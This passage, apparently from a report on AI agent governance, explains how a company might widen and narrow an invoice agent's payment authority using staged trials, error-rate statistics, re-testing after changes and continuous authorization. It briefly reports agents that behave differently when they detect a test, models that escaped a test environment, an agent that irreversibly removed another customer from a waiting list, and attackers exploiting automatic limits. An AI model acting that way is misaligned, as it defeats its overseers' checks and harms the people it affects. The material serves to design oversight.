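Sometimes no single step is at fault. Suppose a supplier's agent warns of a shortage, and a retailer's agent responds with a larger order. The supplier's agent takes the order as a sign of rising demand and warns of a worse shortage, so the retailer's agent orders still more. The retailer ends up with far too much stock, although each agent responded reasonably to the other. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and conclude that the result can be attributed only to the agents as a group. They recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance. Between companies, that would mean agreeing in the contract, before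 the agents start trading, how to share such a loss.

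## Widening and narrowing an agent's limits over time

A contract can settle who pays for a loss, but the invoice company still has to decide how much to let its agent do in the first week, when nobody knows how often the agent makes mistakes. The company can start with narrow limits and widen them as it gathers evidence. It also has to be ready to narrow them again, because evidence about an agent goes out of date.

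### Five stages

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) grade an agent separately for each skill. The agent starts by observing, then drafts work that has no effect, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels for coding agents, from one that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys it unattended, and names the evidence each level requires. For example, an agent may return its edits without step-by-step approval only if the system has verified or flagged every claim the agent makes about them.

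The table applies the idea to the invoice agent, with invented numbers. The payment count starts with the agent's first live request for approval.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Process past invoices in a test ledger | Correct results on 1,000 past invoices, including the disputed ones; no attempt to exceed a limit | Head of accounts payable |
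| Proposals only | Propose payments for live invoices, which clerks pay as before | 250 proposals that agree with the clerks' own decisions | Head of accounts payable |
| Action with approval | Schedule a payment once a clerk approves it | 750 correct requests in a row, confirmed against suppliers' statements | Head of accounts payable and finance director |
| Small limits | Schedule payments of up to £500 without approval | 3,000 correct requests in a row | Finance director |
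| Wider limits | Schedule payments of up to £2,000, and later £5,000 | 7,500 correct requests in a row for the £5,000 limit | Finance director, at each increase |

At the proposal stage, clerks should decide on each payment before they see the agent's version, because a clerk who sees it first may simply agree. At the approval stage, the company should score the agent's requests as they stood before any correction, because the agent still made a mistake if a payment went to the right account only after a clerk fixed it.

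Weber and Taneja require both good results and a recorded decision by a person before an agent's limits are widened. If the wider limits lead to a loss, the record shows who accepted the risk. They measure results by the share of outputs that a person had to correct, which must fall below a set threshold and below its level three batches earlier. Read literally, the second condition would hold back an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its share could not fall.

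Like Mitchell and colleagues, Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Their pilot measured the quality of a model's answers to sets of 40 to 60 prompts. It did not test whether the promotion rule picks out reliable agents.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent makes n payments and none is wrong. If each payment has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

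(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To claim that at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs about 3,000 correct payments in a row. That would take 60 invoice runs, or 12 weeks at one run per working day.

The company doesn't have to wait 12 weeks before it lets the agent pay anything alone. It can instead choose a payment limit that keeps the expected loss within £50 a run even if the error rate is at the upper bound. With 50 payments a run and half of each wrong payment recoverable, this means:

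50 × (3/n) × limit × 0.5 = £50, so the limit in pounds is 2n/3

| Correct payments in a row | Runs | Upper bound on the error rate | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 | 1 in 250 | £500 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | £2,000 |
| 7,500 | 150 | 1 in 2,500 | £5,000 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound. A rule that allows no mistakes will also fail some good agents. An agent that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong would complete 3,000 without a mistake only 74% of the time. After one mistake, the company would need about 4,750 payments in total, with no further mistakes, to support the claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000. But if it always extends a failed trial in this way, an agent whose true rate is one in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company should therefore decide before the trial whether to allow an extension and, if so, lengthen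 the trial to compensate.

### How a clean record can mislead

The calculation includes only mistakes that somebody finds. If the company's checks find 80% of wrong payments, the company needs 3,750 apparently correct payments to support an error rate of one in 1,000. If they find only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, it needs about 22,000 payments, or 441 runs. A supplier's statement is better evidence than the clerk's approval because it would reveal mistakes that a tired clerk missed.

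Payments are not independent either. An agent that reads one supplier's invoices correctly in January will probably do so in February, so 3,000 payments to the same 40 suppliers partly repeat the same 40 tests. In the extreme case, the agent gets a given supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, and the record shows only that it would fail with at most about 7% of similar new suppliers. If a single misreading can spoil a whole batch, 60 clean runs count as only 60 trials, and up to one run in 20 could still go wrong.

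The work may also get harder as the limits widen. Only about 8% of invoices differ from their orders, so a record of 3,000 payments contains about 240 such invoices, enough to support an error rate of one in 80. Shajari similarly argues that simulated trading can show that an agent respects its limits but not how its orders would move real prices. The company can reduce this problem by scoring the agent's requests for larger payments while clerks still approve them, so that it has a record for those payments before it stops checking them.

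Shajari also warns that an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Even genuine, recent test results could then overstate how well it behaves in real use.

No practical trial would reveal the rarest losses. To show that the agent makes an £80,000 change to bank details no more than once in 10,000 runs, the company would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take 120 years. It therefore has to prevent such changes through the harness, however good the agent's record is.

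### Changes that void the record

The 3/n rule assumes that the agent making the next payment is the same one that made the last 3,000. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat an agent as the model plus its instructions, memory, tools and subagents. They ask after which changes an old permission should remain valid. The table lists four of their classes of change, with examples for the invoice agent.

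| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model, or the agent saves a supplier's wording as a standing rule | Test the agent again |
| Tools or credentials | A new tool can search the shared drive | Work out again what the agent can affect, and narrow its permissions or request new ones |
| Delegation | The agent starts to use subagents | Give each subagent only the authority its part of the task needs |
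| Phase of the task | The agent moves from drafting the payment list to scheduling payments | Require separate permission for the new phase |

The change of phase is easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. Only the consequences of its next action are different.

Zhang and Zhang propose specifying in advance the kinds of change after which each permission remains valid. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be within its limits. Each permission also has a fixed ceiling that good performance can't raise. One reason is that skill at a task doesn't show that an agent can resist an attacker's instructions. Another is that an agent's own session often produces the logs and test results that count in its favour, so an attacker who controlled the agent could use them to gain more authority.

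The proof shows that no action can have effects beyond the ceiling if software outside the agent's control checks every action and never underestimates its effects, and if agents never pass on more authority than they have. This result therefore applies to a real company only as far as its systems meet those conditions.

Re-testing can be much faster than the first trial. The company can keep 3,000 past invoices with their confirmed outcomes and have the new model process copies of them overnight. If 12 results differ from the confirmed outcomes, a clerk has to read only those 12. The engineers must not use the same invoices to adjust the prompt, or the agent may do better on them than on new ones. A replay cannot reproduce everything that happens in live work, so the agent should return to the approval stage for a few runs before it regains its old limits. *Soei* proposes automatic demotion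 when a measure passes its threshold in replayed tests or live results, for instance after a model upgrade.

### What should narrow the limits at once

Widening should wait for a signature, but narrowing should not. The harness should reduce the agent's authority first and leave people to investigate afterwards. For the invoice agent, the triggers could include:

- any attempt to change bank details or get round a refusal;
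- a new model, prompt or tool that nobody has tested;
- a fault in the payment log, the spending counter or the check before the cut-off;
- clerks missing too many planted mistakes;
- invoices unlike those in the trial, such as the first batch from a newly acquired subsidiary;
- two wrong payments within 1,000.

One wrong payment is a poor trigger for narrowing an agent's limits because even a good agent eventually makes a mistake. The company makes 12,500 payments a year, so an agent that gets one in 10,000 wrong would make at least one mistake in about 71% of years. That agent has about a 0.5% chance of making two or more mistakes in a given 1,000 payments, whereas an agent that gets one in 100 wrong would almost certainly make at least two. Weber and Taneja also use a rate rather than a single error, to stop an agent moving repeatedly between tiers. Shajari suggests a waiting period before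 an agent regains authority.

Attackers can exploit automatic narrowing. The invoice agent's envelope stops a run when three invoices in a row have no matching order, so anyone who emails three fake invoices could hold up payments to every supplier. Shajari calls this an "authority-denial attack". The company could limit the disruption by sending that sender's invoices to a clerk and letting the agent process the rest.

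### Continuous authorization

Shajari's proposal recalculates an agent's authority whenever a relevant change occurs. The system first decides which evidence still counts. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. If the invoice company starts receiving euro invoices, its test results for sterling invoices remain valid but don't apply to the new ones. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as that the model is reliable enough to place orders. A policy then turns those claims into limits, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent acts for.

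One limit is the agent's level on Shajari's autonomy scale, which runs from A0 to A4. At A1 the agent may propose consequential actions but not carry them out, while at A3 it acts alone within set bounds.

Shajari tested the system with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 an order, but the policy allowed the agent only $10,000 at A3. When the market entered conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the system reduced the agent to A1, cut the order limit to $1,000 and removed its permission to trade live. The agent and its test results had not changed. The system restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned.

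Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's theme had no effect. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence and market change left the agent at A3 with a $5,000 limit and permission to trade live. The limits therefore depend on both the evidence and how much risk someone decides to accept.

These tests show that the program follows its rules. Shajari, who has patent applications pending in this area, wrote both the rules and the scenarios and fed each change directly into the system. The tests therefore don't show whether a real monitor would notice a disrupted market in time, and the agent keeps its old authority until something detects the disruption. They also covered the recovery of lost authority but not gradual widening from a low start, which a company with a new agent needs.

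### The dispute over pace

On 1 May 2026, the US cyber agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the text published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should expect unexpected behaviour and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

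On a strict reading, the invoice agent should never make payments. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect some agents to go beyond low-risk work. Their advice on evaluation is also hard to put into practice, because they warn that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation that accepted this warning would have little basis for widening any limit. NSA (2026) presents the guidance as advice on critical infrastructure, including defence, where a failure could do far more harm than a misdirected payment, and this may partly explain the agencies' caution.

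The guidance illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios and gives no incident rates. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

Two later notices from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describe real cases. The July notice cites the OpenAI test in which models escaped their environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, partly through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards for that test. The August notice describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, and then could not reverse the removal. These cases show that agents can seriously exceed their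 limits, but not how often they do, or whether widening their limits more slowly would have prevented these incidents.

Part of the case for widening limits faster is that overly tight limits cause problems. Zhang and Zhang argue that a narrow permission that never changes will eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work, or produce so many requests for confirmation that people tire of them. Weber and Taneja argue that heavy oversight limits how far companies can expand their use of agents. Neither paper measures these effects. The Australian Signals Directorate also accepts that delay has drawbacks, since it says in its July notice that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence and encourages organisations to keep adopting AI.

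Rapid progress adds to the pressure. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and Anthropic's "deployment overhang" suggests that people already give models less autonomy than they could handle. If the invoice company adopted a new model every three months and restarted its count each time, the agent would never get much past the £2,000 limit. That is a good reason to re-test faster, but the tests are still needed because a 50% time horizon is weak evidence of whether the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong.

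Neither side compares organisations that widened limits quickly with similar ones that did so slowly. A company can still estimate what caution would cost. Suppose clerks review the invoice agent's first 3,000 payments at £2 each and catch 80% of the wrong ones, and each mistake they miss costs £1,000. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the company spends £6,000 to prevent £2,400 of losses. If one in 100 is wrong, the same reviews prevent £24,000 of losses. If these are the only two possible error rates, the reviews are worthwhile when the company thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its agent has the higher one.

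Most of that protection comes early. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the clerks have a 91% chance of catching at least one mistake in the first 300 payments, which cost only £600 to review. For losses of this size, the company can therefore start cautiously and widen the limits within weeks.
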